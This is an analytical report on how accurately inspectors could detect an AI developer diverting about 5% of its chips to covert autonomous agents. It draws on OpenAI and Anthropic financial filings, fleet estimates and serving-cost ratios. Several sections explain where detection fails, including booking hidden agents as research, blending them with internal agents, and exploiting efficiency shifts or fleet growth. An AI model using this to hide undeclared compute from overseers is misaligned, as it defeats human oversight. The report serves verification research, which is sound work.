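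Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Six weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, OpenAI told investors that its revenue for July to September was $10 billion, a rate of only $40 billion a year.

A change of definition explains most of the difference. Mills (2026) found in a follow-up, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. On that basis, its annualised revenue was $50 billion.

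The rest comes from growth during the quarter. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* warns that a run rate can mislead, since it often rests on a single month's revenue. For a company growing this fast, the latest month is much better than the average one. Mills's first report put growth since the start of the quarter at more than 70%. If that also holds on OpenAI's own basis, and growth was steady:

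run rate at the start of the quarter: $50 billion ÷ 1.7 = $29 billion

average over the quarter: $39 billion

revenue for the quarter: $39 billion ÷ 4 = $9.7 billion

This is close to the reported $10 billion. The same calculation from $70 billion gives $13.6 billion, so the quarter's revenue supports the lower run rate.

The change of definition also distorted OpenAI's apparent growth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) compared the September figure with one of more than $40 billion from August. Sacra reports that the run rate had grown 35% by the middle of August, which would bring it from $29 billion to about $40 billion. The August figure therefore seems to follow OpenAI's own definition. If so, revenue grew about 25% between the two reports, from $40 billion to $50 billion, and the other $20 billion came from counting partner sales differently.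 However, Sacra also dates the $40 billion to July, which fits less well.

Run rates can also exclude some revenue. The $10 billion of annual recurring revenue that OpenAI announced in June 2025 left out licensing revenue and large one-time deals, according to Zitron. An inspector who used that figure would have missed any inference compute that those deals paid for.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. At 57 cents of serving cost per dollar of revenue and $2 per chip-hour, a $70 billion run rate implies 2.3 million H100e for serving, while a quarter with $10 billion of revenue implies 1.3 million. The 57 cents dates from 2025 and may be too high or too low after this year's price cuts, but an error would change both estimates by the same proportion.

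OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the fleet to compare these with. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. From $16.3 billion in 2025, that would mean about $12 billion a quarter in 2026, enough to rent 2.8 million H100e. OpenAI could have spent that much. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, which makes total costs nearly $21 billion.

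Based on the quarter's revenue, serving uses just under half of this fleet, which leaves 1.5 million H100e for research and everything else. Based on the $70 billion run rate, it uses more than four fifths and leaves only 500,000. If OpenAI had declared 500,000 H100e for research, an inspector using the run rate would have found no discrepancy, while one using the quarter's revenue would have found another million H100e unaccounted for.

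## Anthropic's share prospectus: shared chips, internal use and a fast-changing cost of serving

Outsiders can study Anthropic using its own filings instead of leaks. On 26 October 2026 the company filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on 2 November it filed an amendment with third-quarter results. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The prospectus gives the company's total spending on computing and the part spent on serving customers, whereas sources on OpenAI disagree about both figures for that company. However, Anthropic alone decides how much of its total to count as spending on serving customers.

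### Filed figures and estimates

The table combines three figures from the filing with two estimates from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
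| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimated |

The last row is what remains of the compute bill after subtracting cost of revenue and free access. It is a minimum because the figure for free access is a maximum. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured its spending on research computing, and the $5.93 billion would include any use that Anthropic had not mentioned.

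Earlier reports support the filed totals. Epoch AI relied on press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The prospectus gives $7.3 billion for computing capacity that year, 7% more, according to the Wall Street Journal as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Zitron claimed in 2025 that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion at Amazon's cloud service through September, on estimated revenue of $2.55 billion, according to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. The filed figures for those nine months are $2.5 billion of revenue and about $4.4 billion of computing, the latter calculated from the growth rate. Subtracting Zitron's Amazon figure leaves about $1.7 billion for Google and other suppliers, which is plausible. None of these reports shows how much of the spending went on serving customers.

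### Using last year's ratio

In the first half of 2025, serving cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue ($1.02 billion ÷ $1.16 billion). A year later it cost 15 cents. An inspector who had only the 2025 ratio and the 2026 revenue would calculate:

$16.29 billion × 0.88 = $14.3 billion

This is six times the serving cost in Anthropic's filing and 60% more than the company spent on computing for all purposes. At $2 per chip-hour, that amount would pay for 1.65 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.03 million for Anthropic's whole compute bill.

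An inspector who got an impossible result would at least know to look for a newer ratio. A ratio of 50 cents would give no such sign of error, because the serving cost it implies, $8.1 billion, fits within the compute bill. That leaves only $800 million for everything else, and an inspector who accepted the figure would overlook most of the chips Anthropic uses for research.

The opposite mistake, applying the 2026 figure of 15 cents to the first half of 2025, would make an honest developer look suspicious. The predicted serving cost would be about $170 million. The other $850 million that Anthropic spent on serving, more than a third of its compute bill, would appear not to have gone to serving customers.

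### Why serving took a smaller part of each dollar

The ratio is the product of two others:

serving cost ÷ revenue = (serving cost ÷ total compute) × (total compute ÷ revenue)

first half of 2025: 44% × $2.01 = 88 cents

first half of 2026: 27% × $0.55 = 15 cents

Most of the fall comes from the second factor. Anthropic's compute bill grew nearly fourfold while its revenue grew fourteenfold. The company links this to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It records the expense as the chips become available, whether or not there is demand for them, so when demand surges, sales can grow without adding to the expense.

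Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A developer in that position has few idle chips and little reason to offer discounts. Tom's Hardware infers that the shortage kept serving costs down, because Anthropic could not have spent more on serving without more chips.

Price cuts raise the ratio unless serving becomes cheaper too. Anthropic says both its prices and its serving costs fell in September. It says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. It attributes each saving to a lower price and greater efficiency, and says it achieved them "while preserving our margins".

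If that claim is right, an inspector could keep using the same serving cost per dollar after September. The estimate based on token counts would need more revision, starting with new prices and throughputs, which go out of date quickly at Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) reports that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Throughputs measured in March would therefore apply to less than a fifth of that quarter's sales.

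The filing has evidence for all these causes but doesn't show how much each contributed. An inspector therefore couldn't use them to predict next year's ratio and would have to ask for a new ratio every quarter.

### The third quarter

Anthropic's compute costs rose relative to its revenue in the third quarter, as the quarterly figures in the table show. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue for the last two quarters, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives the latest compute cost. The other figures are approximate because they are derived from half-year and annual totals, published growth rates and Anthropic's figures for revenue per dollar of compute.

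| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Compute (billions) | Compute per dollar of revenue | Average H100e at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.37 | $0.93 | $2.50 | 220,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 | $1.40 | $1.78 | 320,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 | $2.05 | $1.49 | 460,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1 | $2.9 | $1.40 | 660,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 | $3.39 | $0.72 | 780,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 | $5.56 | $0.48 | 1.27 million |
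| Q3 2026 | $16.96 | $9.9 | $0.58 | 2.24 million |

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the change mainly on capacity bought through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts and made up $5 billion, or half, of the third-quarter compute bill.

The cost of serving customers depends on how much of the expensive short-term capacity they used. At the first half's rate of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving would have cost $2.5 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic had assigned all the short-term capacity to customers, serving would have cost at least $5 billion, or 29 cents per dollar. Revenue and total compute are the same in both cases, so an inspector with only those two figures could not tell which was true.

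The ratio may well rise further. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. Three months at that rate would cost nearly as much as all of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, fall due within 12 months. The company spent about $22 billion on compute over the previous 12 months.

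Anthropic warns that its margins may narrow as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. An inspector would then see capacity jump while sales lagged, just as they would if the developer had diverted a large amount of compute. The developer would also have spare chips that cost nothing extra to use. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay at least $269 billion in total regardless of use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

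### From dollars to chips

The first half of 2026 had 4,344 hours. Dividing the half-year's costs by those hours and by a price per H100e-hour gives the average number of chips in each category:

| Use | At $1.20 | At $2.00 | At $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 457,000 | 274,000 | 219,000 |
| Free access, at most | 123,000 | 74,000 | 59,000 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.14 million | 683,000 | 546,000 |
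| Total | 1.72 million | 1.03 million | 824,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's compute spending over the next six months would pay for fewer than that on average, even though its quarterly compute bill nearly doubled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Its spending rate around the turn of the year would pay for only about 720,000 H100e at $2 an hour. The price would have to be about $1.21 to match Epoch AI's estimate.

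A price that low is possible because Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and these may cost less than Nvidia's for the same number of on-paper operations. Epoch AI may also have counted chips on which cloud companies host Claude at their own expense, or its estimate may be too high. The filing doesn't settle this because it doesn't give the share of each type of chip or the electrical power they draw.

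The two methods agree much better for early 2025. At $2 an hour, Anthropic's bill for the first quarter would cover an average of 220,000 H100e, and Epoch AI put the fleet at 209,000 at the end of 2024. But Epoch AI got its figure by dividing the spending reported in the press by a price of $1.95 an hour, so the agreement mostly confirms the press reports and is little evidence about the price.

Short-term contracts make a single price less suitable. Suppose the $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter cost $3 per H100e-hour and the rest cost $2. The average fleet would then be 1.86 million H100e instead of the 2.24 million in the quarterly table. That difference of 380,000 is larger than the number of chips that served customers in the first half, calculated at $2 per H100e-hour. A contract's price can also change during its term. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's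 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), SpaceXAI charges different fees while it is still delivering capacity. An inspector would therefore need the number of chips delivered under each contract as well as the bill.

### Dividing the cost of shared chips

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them. A chip may serve customer requests in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Accountants have to assign its rent to some category for both periods, and for any time it sits idle.

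There are several reasonable ways to split the cost of shared chips. One is to count only the hours chips spend answering customers as a serving cost. Another is to count every chip needed to meet peak customer demand, because Anthropic would have to rent those chips anyway. On the day for which DeepSeek published data, peak use was 23% above the average. If the $2.38 billion follows the first method and Anthropic's traffic varies as much as DeepSeek's did, the second method would give $2.92 billion. The difference would be enough to rent 62,000 H100e at $2 an hour, but it would come entirely from the choice of accounting method.

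The way Anthropic divides its compute bill may also explain part of the fall in serving cost. Cost of revenue was 44% of the bill in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. Research may have taken a larger share of the chips, or Anthropic may have changed how it divides the bill. If the share had stayed at 44%, serving would have cost $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 24 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 15. The difference corresponds to about 180,000 H100e, and only Anthropic's internal records can show what those chips were used for.

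The division also affects how profitable the company looks. OnlyCFO calculates that moving half of all research and development costs into cost of revenue would reduce Anthropic's gross margin for the half-year from about 85% to 55.5%. The choice of half is arbitrary, and most companies book development costs as Anthropic does. But any developer seeking investment has a reason to classify chip time as research when the category is uncertain. A developer hiding undeclared work would do the same, so an inspector could infer little from that classification.

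Anthropic's revenue includes the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep on sales through their marketplaces. These sales brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Subtracting that $2.7 billion from revenue puts the cost of serving at between 17 and 18 cents for each remaining dollar. OpenAI's revenue leaves out some fees of this kind, so an inspector would need to make this adjustment before comparing the two companies.

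Outsiders have guessed how much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026), an investor note from early September, assumes that Anthropic has 2 gigawatts of capacity on average in 2026, uses 60% of it and sells half to customers at $1.75 per million tokens. These assumptions imply $45 billion of revenue for the year. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so the forecast looks somewhat low but reasonable.

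The filing suggests that 22V Research's assumed customer share of 50% was much too high, since customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of the year. With 27%, the same calculation gives about $24 billion, which Anthropic had already passed by September. At least one of 22V Research's other assumptions must therefore have been too low, which offset most of the error in the customer share. An inspector could make the same offsetting errors and mistake the match with reported revenue for confirmation.

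### What auditors check

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's annual accounts as a whole present its finances fairly under accounting rules. The auditor would normally first compare the compute bill with contracts, invoices and payments, and check that the company divides shared costs by a reasonable method. This makes the annual totals much more trustworthy than leaked figures. But the opinion doesn't normally cover the half-year and quarterly figures that almost all the calculations above depend on.

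Auditors also ignore errors too small to mislead investors. One rule of thumb sets the limit at up to 1% of revenue. For Anthropic, 1% of first-half revenue would be $163 million, enough to rent about 19,000 H100e for six months. An auditor may accept a larger error in how costs are split between cost of revenue and research, because moving costs between those lines doesn't change the operating result.

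Above all, an auditor doesn't examine what the chips computed. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, runs secret agents on them and books the rent as research. The auditor could approve the accounts without making a mistake, because the developer really did rent the chips and pay for them. If the agents were doing research of some kind, even the classification could be correct. The choice of audit firm therefore matters little here, although OnlyCFO stresses that Anthropic used Grant Thornton, which is not one of the four largest firms, until about a year before listing. A larger firm would not have looked at job logs either.

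The SEC doesn't fill this gap. The prospectus carries the standard notice that the commission has not judged whether it is accurate or adequate. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), SEC staff may ask a company to clarify its accounting policies or support its business claims before listing. The staff focus on what investors need to know, and the public had to wait even for some of that. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its initial confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October prospectus. The November amendment was the first to give the total, $895.4 billion.

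Once auditors have confirmed how much a developer paid each cloud company, an inspector could ask those companies how many chips it rented for that money. That would establish the size of the fleet, but the inspector would still have to find out from the developer what the chips were used for.

### Agents inside the company

Anthropic's own use of Claude earns no revenue, and Tom's Hardware puts the cost of that use under research and development, along with training. Internal use is evidently heavy. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. It has also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its internal platform, or between five and six for each of its 5,300 employees.

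A count of agents doesn't tell an inspector how many chips they need, because an agent waiting for a test to finish uses almost none. A rough maximum comes from supposing that all 30,000 run on Opus 5.5 and write 50 tokens per second without pause. With 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, and 80% of the input cached, a customer would pay 4.4 cents per request:

30,000 × 50 = 1.5 million output tokens per second

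over 30 days: 3.9 trillion output tokens, or 3.9 billion requests

3.9 billion × 4.4 cents = $170 million at list price

$170 million × 15 cents of serving cost per dollar = $25 million

$25 million ÷ ($2 × 720 hours) = 17,000 H100e

That is less than 2% of Anthropic's average fleet in the first half of 2026. If the agents write only a tenth of the time, they need about 1,700. The estimate would be higher if the agents used a model that needed more compute per token, worked with longer inputs or ran faster.

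Meta reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI estimates at about a million output tokens per employee per day. At that rate, Anthropic's staff would need only about 700 H100e. The 30,000 agents would produce 24 times as much per employee if they never paused, and 2.4 times as much if they wrote a tenth of the time. Neither result is suspicious, because a company that builds coding agents probably uses them more than Meta does. But an inspector who applied Meta's rate could expect 700 chips when the developer declared 17,000, and would have no good basis for calling the declaration too high.

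Internal agents are the legitimate use that is hardest to tell from undeclared agents. Both can run the same model with the same software on the same chips, so physical measurements can't separate them, and neither is invoiced. Free users aren't invoiced either, but they have accounts and connect from outside the developer's network, while internal and undeclared agents can both work entirely within it.

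Even a paying customer may be using a model in a forbidden way. According to OnlyCFO, Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from companies using its products in violation of its policies, mostly to improve their own models. An inspector can question those companies, but has no other company to question about internal agents, because the developer wrote the task, ran the model and kept the only record.

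An agent's work may provide some evidence. If its job was to write software, the inspector can look for its changes in the codebase and ask the employee who requested them. This would account for many coding agents but be less useful for research agents, since a legitimate experiment may fail and leave only a log. A hidden agent could also do real programming work for a project that the developer isn't allowed to pursue, and its job record might look ordinary.

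A developer could charge its own teams for tokens, as some companies do with other shared services. Every agent would then have a budget and a named team, and the inspector could ask to see the results of randomly chosen jobs. But the developer would be both the seller and the buyer, so it could falsify these internal bills much more easily than a customer's invoice.

Heavy legitimate use also makes a small addition hard to notice. Another 3,000 agents would increase the number Anthropic reported by a tenth and, on the assumptions above, need at most 1,700 H100e. That is less than the roughly 5,000 H100e by which the estimate of the whole fleet changes when the assumed chip-hour price goes from $2.00 to $2.01.

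## A test: would diverting five per cent of a developer's chips show up?

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1.19 million H100e, the size Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and secretly uses 5% of them, about 60,000, to run autonomous agents. At $2 per chip-hour, the diverted chips would cost about $1.05 billion a year to rent. At Epoch AI's average of 865 H100e per megawatt for this fleet, they would draw about 69 megawatts.

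### What 60,000 H100e could run

One GB200 rack equals about 182 H100e, so the developer has diverted about 330 racks. The table uses the throughputs per rack for the open model Kimi K2.6 from the estimate of Google's chips. Each agent generates 35 output tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users find acceptable. The last column is for a model that needs ten times as much chip time per token.

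| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Agents on Kimi K2.6 | Agents on a model ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 132 million | 3.8 million | 380,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 40 million | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 3.3 million | 94,000 | 9,400 |

Agents tend to work with long inputs, so the last row is the safest guide. Its 94,000 agents would write about 285 billion tokens a day, 1.7 times as many as DeepSeek's models produced on the day for which it published data. Meta's 85,000 employees use about a million output tokens each per day, which adds up to less than a third of the agents' total.

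A factor of ten is probably too high for today's models. Output from Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, ten times the price of Kimi K2.6, but some of that difference is presumably profit. Even so, 9,400 agents would be nearly twice the number of Anthropic's employees.

The true number of agents could be higher than the table suggests. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens afresh each time. Most of an agent's input stays the same from one step to the next, so the chips could store the keys and values computed for it and reuse them. These take up about 4.5 gigabytes per agent. A rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and the model's weights fill only 0.5 terabytes, which leaves room for about 2,900 agents. The time needed to read from memory would reduce that number. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds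 per token. With Epoch AI's corrections for real chips, the fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 2.9, which leaves enough time to read the keys and values of about 800 agents. Across 330 racks, the total is about 260,000 agents, although processing new input would reduce it somewhat.

### An outsider with public estimates

Now suppose that an outsider somehow knows exactly how many chips the developer uses for serving and for permitted research, and compares the total with a public estimate of the fleet. For this fleet, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. The estimate is a product of several uncertain numbers, so its errors multiply, and logarithms are the easiest way to handle them. If the errors follow a bell curve in log terms, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures the size of a typical error):

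ln(1.72 million ÷ 842,000) ÷ 3.29 = 0.217

This is an error of about 22% in log terms, so an estimate one standard deviation too high is 1.24 times the true figure.

Whenever the outsider overestimates the fleet, an honest developer will seem to have chips it can't explain. If the outsider is willing to accuse an honest developer one time in twenty, the alarm must allow for an error of 1.645 standard deviations:

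1 − e^(−1.645 × 0.217) = 30%

The outsider must therefore ignore any shortfall of less than 30% of the estimated fleet, or about 360,000 H100e, which is six times the number diverted. Diverting 5% of the chips raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 8%. The chance would reach 90% only if the developer diverted 47% of its fleet.

The same calculation works for the other developers that Epoch AI covers. They include Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division.

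| Developer, end of 2025 | Estimated H100e | 90% interval | Shortfall needed for an alarm | Chance that a 5% diversion sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 24% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 842,000–1.72 million | 30% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 37% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million | 39% | 7% |

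SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, and the company has said how many chips are there. Meta has the widest interval, mainly because outsiders don't know how it divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

Anthropic's interval comes mostly from uncertainty about electrical power. The starting point is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's interval for the power is 992 to 1,889 megawatts, an error of 19.6% in log terms. The number of H100e per megawatt depends on the mix of chips and has an error of 9.4%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

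√(0.196² + 0.094²) = 0.217

The result matches the error of the whole estimate, and most of that error comes from uncertainty about power. An outsider who learned exactly which chips Anthropic used would reduce the total error only from 21.7% to 19.6%, while one who learned the exact power would reduce it to 9.4%. The alarm could then be set at a shortfall of 14%.

The real error may exceed 22%. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power. 42% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 730,000, which is below the bottom of Anthropic's interval. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the mismatch, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one.

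### Adding errors in price, throughput and utilisation

An outsider is unlikely to know exactly how many chips serving takes. Estimating this from revenue requires a realised price, a throughput and a utilisation figure. Suppose these have errors of 30%, 40% and 20% respectively. These are fairly mild assumptions, since applying an outside benchmark to DeepSeek's traffic gave a figure 36% too low, and the possible realised prices for a single Anthropic model differ by a factor of five.

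√(0.30² + 0.40² + 0.20²) = 0.54

The three errors add up to 90%, but the combined error in serving is smaller, 54%, because independent errors often partly cancel. Serving took 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If it takes the same share of the invented fleet, the 54% error equals about 15% of the fleet. Together with the 22% error in the fleet's size, this gives an error of 26%, which raises the shortfall needed for an alarm from 30% to about 35%. If serving took half of the fleet, as at OpenAI, the outsider would need a shortfall of about 43%.

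However, one wrong assumption can affect several inputs at once. Suppose the outsider assumes 8,000 input tokens per request, but customers actually send 25,000. At the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, $1 billion of revenue then stands for 217 trillion tokens instead of 173 trillion, so the outsider's token count is 20% too low. On Kimi K2.6's figures, a rack also processes about 13% fewer tokens per second with the longer requests. Both errors lower the estimate:

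0.80 × 0.87 = 0.69

The outsider would estimate 31% too few chips for serving. The square-root rule doesn't apply here, because neither error can offset the other.

### An inspector who has counted the chips

An inspector with access to the data centres could count the chips and remove the error in the estimate of the fleet's size. Much of the counting might take place at a few sites, because Epoch AI estimates that 470,000 H100e, about two fifths of Anthropic's fleet, were on a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025.

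Suppose the inspector also has token counts for each model and can estimate serving compute to within 10%, taken here as one standard deviation. If serving uses 27% of the fleet, the error is 2.7% of the fleet, or about 32,000 H100e. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of one in twenty would then go off at a remainder of only 4.4% of the fleet. The 5% diversion is slightly larger, so it would set off the alarm 58% of the time.

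This result depends heavily on the share of its compute that a developer uses for serving. Epoch AI has compiled research and inference spending from press reports and share prospectuses for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million and $38 million respectively over nine months, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million over six. The table also includes OpenAI's rough half-and-half split and the figures Anthropic filed for 2026.

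| Developer and period | Serving share of compute | Remainder needed for an alarm | Chance that a 5% diversion sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 8.2% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 27% | 4.4% | 58% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | 3.5% | 77% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 0.8% | nearly 100% |

The check's near-perfect result for Z.ai depends on the table's assumption that the inspector knows exactly how much compute went to permitted research, which is 95% of Z.ai's total. If the developer declared its covert agents as research, the remainder would be zero and the check would not detect them, however precisely the inspector had measured serving.

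### What the research compute was for

According to Tom's Hardware, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The same share of the hypothetical fleet would be about 790,000 H100e, and one in thirteen of those chips would be running covert agents.

An inspector might try to account for research by adding up what it took to train the models that the developer released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made this comparison for three companies. They took the number of operations in each final training run, i.e. the run that produces the released model, and converted it into dollars:

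cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in most training, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. They compared each company's research spending with the models it released about a quarter later.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
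|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on work such as smaller experiments, generating training data and training unreleased models. At these shares, final training runs would account for between 76,000 and 178,000 of the invented developer's research chips. More than 600,000 research chips would have produced no public model, and the 60,000 diverted chips would be at most a tenth of those. This is only a rough guide because the shares come from other companies and earlier years, but the shares would have to be several times higher before the diverted chips stood out.

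The cost of the final runs is also hard to estimate. MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator, for which Denain and Wu give a median of $18 million and a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. That interval is $46 million wide, a third of what MiniMax spent on research compute, whereas diverting 5% of the company's total compute would have cost only about $9 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

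Denain and Wu measured spending, which isn't proportional to the number of operations. Chips do less work per dollar during research than in a final training run, because they sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail. An inspector would therefore learn little from finding that a developer's research chips had performed few operations for their cost.

Job records would be far more useful than sales here. If one research chip-hour in thirteen went to covert agents, a random sample of 30 chip-hours would include at least one of them nine times in ten. This works only if the sample comes from a complete list of jobs and the inspector can recognise a covert job.

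### Watching for a sudden rise

Comparing one quarter with the next removes constant errors. If the inspector's throughput figure is always 10% too high, the remainder is too large by about the same share of the fleet every quarter, so the change between quarters is still roughly right. Errors that vary don't cancel, and because the comparison includes one from each quarter, their combined effect is √2 times as large as in a single measurement. Comparing quarters is therefore more accurate than a single measurement only if the varying part of the error is smaller than the fixed part.

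Suppose that the inspector has counted the chips, knows the research compute, and has an error in serving that varies by only 3% between quarters:

√2 × 3% × 27% = 1.1% of the fleet

The alarm could then go off at a rise of 1.9%, and a sudden diversion of 5% would almost certainly trigger it. A diversion that grew by 1.25% of the fleet each quarter would usually not trigger the alarm, even though it would reach 5% within a year.

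Serving efficiency is rarely that steady. At Anthropic, serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from 88 cents to 15 cents in a year. If a new model let the invented developer serve the same customers with a fifth less compute, it would free about 64,000 H100e, slightly more than the diversion. An inspector who didn't know about the improvement would assume those chips were still serving customers, so unexplained capacity wouldn't change if the developer moved them to covert agents. The inspector could just as easily suspect an honest developer. If customers started sending longer requests, the developer would need more chips for the same number of tokens, and the inspector would see a sudden rise in unexplained capacity.

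The fleet may also grow too fast for a change of 5% to stand out. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e in 2025. At a steady rate, it would have grown by 5% every ten days, so an inspector who compared a chip count with serving records from ten days earlier would find a false remainder as large as the diversion. There is also a delay before new chips are used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has reported a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, though it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. At Anthropic's rate of growth, chips delivered in the latest three months would make up over a third of the fleet.

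Spending is an even worse guide to sudden changes. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's compute expenses rose 382% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Part of the latest rise comes from the higher price of short-term compute.

One contract suggests how high prices can be. Under an agreement described in SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing at SpaceX's Colossus sites. According to Epoch AI, this covers all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the total is 300,000 H100e, the price is $5.70 per H100e-hour. An inspector who saw only the payment and assumed a price of $2 per H100e-hour would infer about 860,000 H100e. The extra 560,000 would not exist, but they would look like a diversion nine times as large as the one in this test.

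### How many alarms would be real

With an error rate of one in twenty, an inspector who checked five honest developers every quarter would make 20 checks a year and raise one false alarm on average. The same developer might be flagged repeatedly if the inspector's throughput figure for it was too high for several quarters, and the repetition would look like stronger evidence of diversion than it was.

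Real diversions may also be rare, in which case most alarms would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one check in 100 involves a 5% diversion, though nobody knows the true rate. In 10,000 checks, the inspector who has counted the chips and knows the research compute would catch 58 of the 100 diversions. The other 9,900 checks would produce 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. For the outsider who relies on public estimates of the fleet, about one in 60 would be real.

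The inspector could demand a larger remainder before raising the alarm, but would then miss more diversions.

| False alarms per honest check | Remainder needed for an alarm | 5% diversions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.4% | 58% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.3% | 32% | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11% | 52% |

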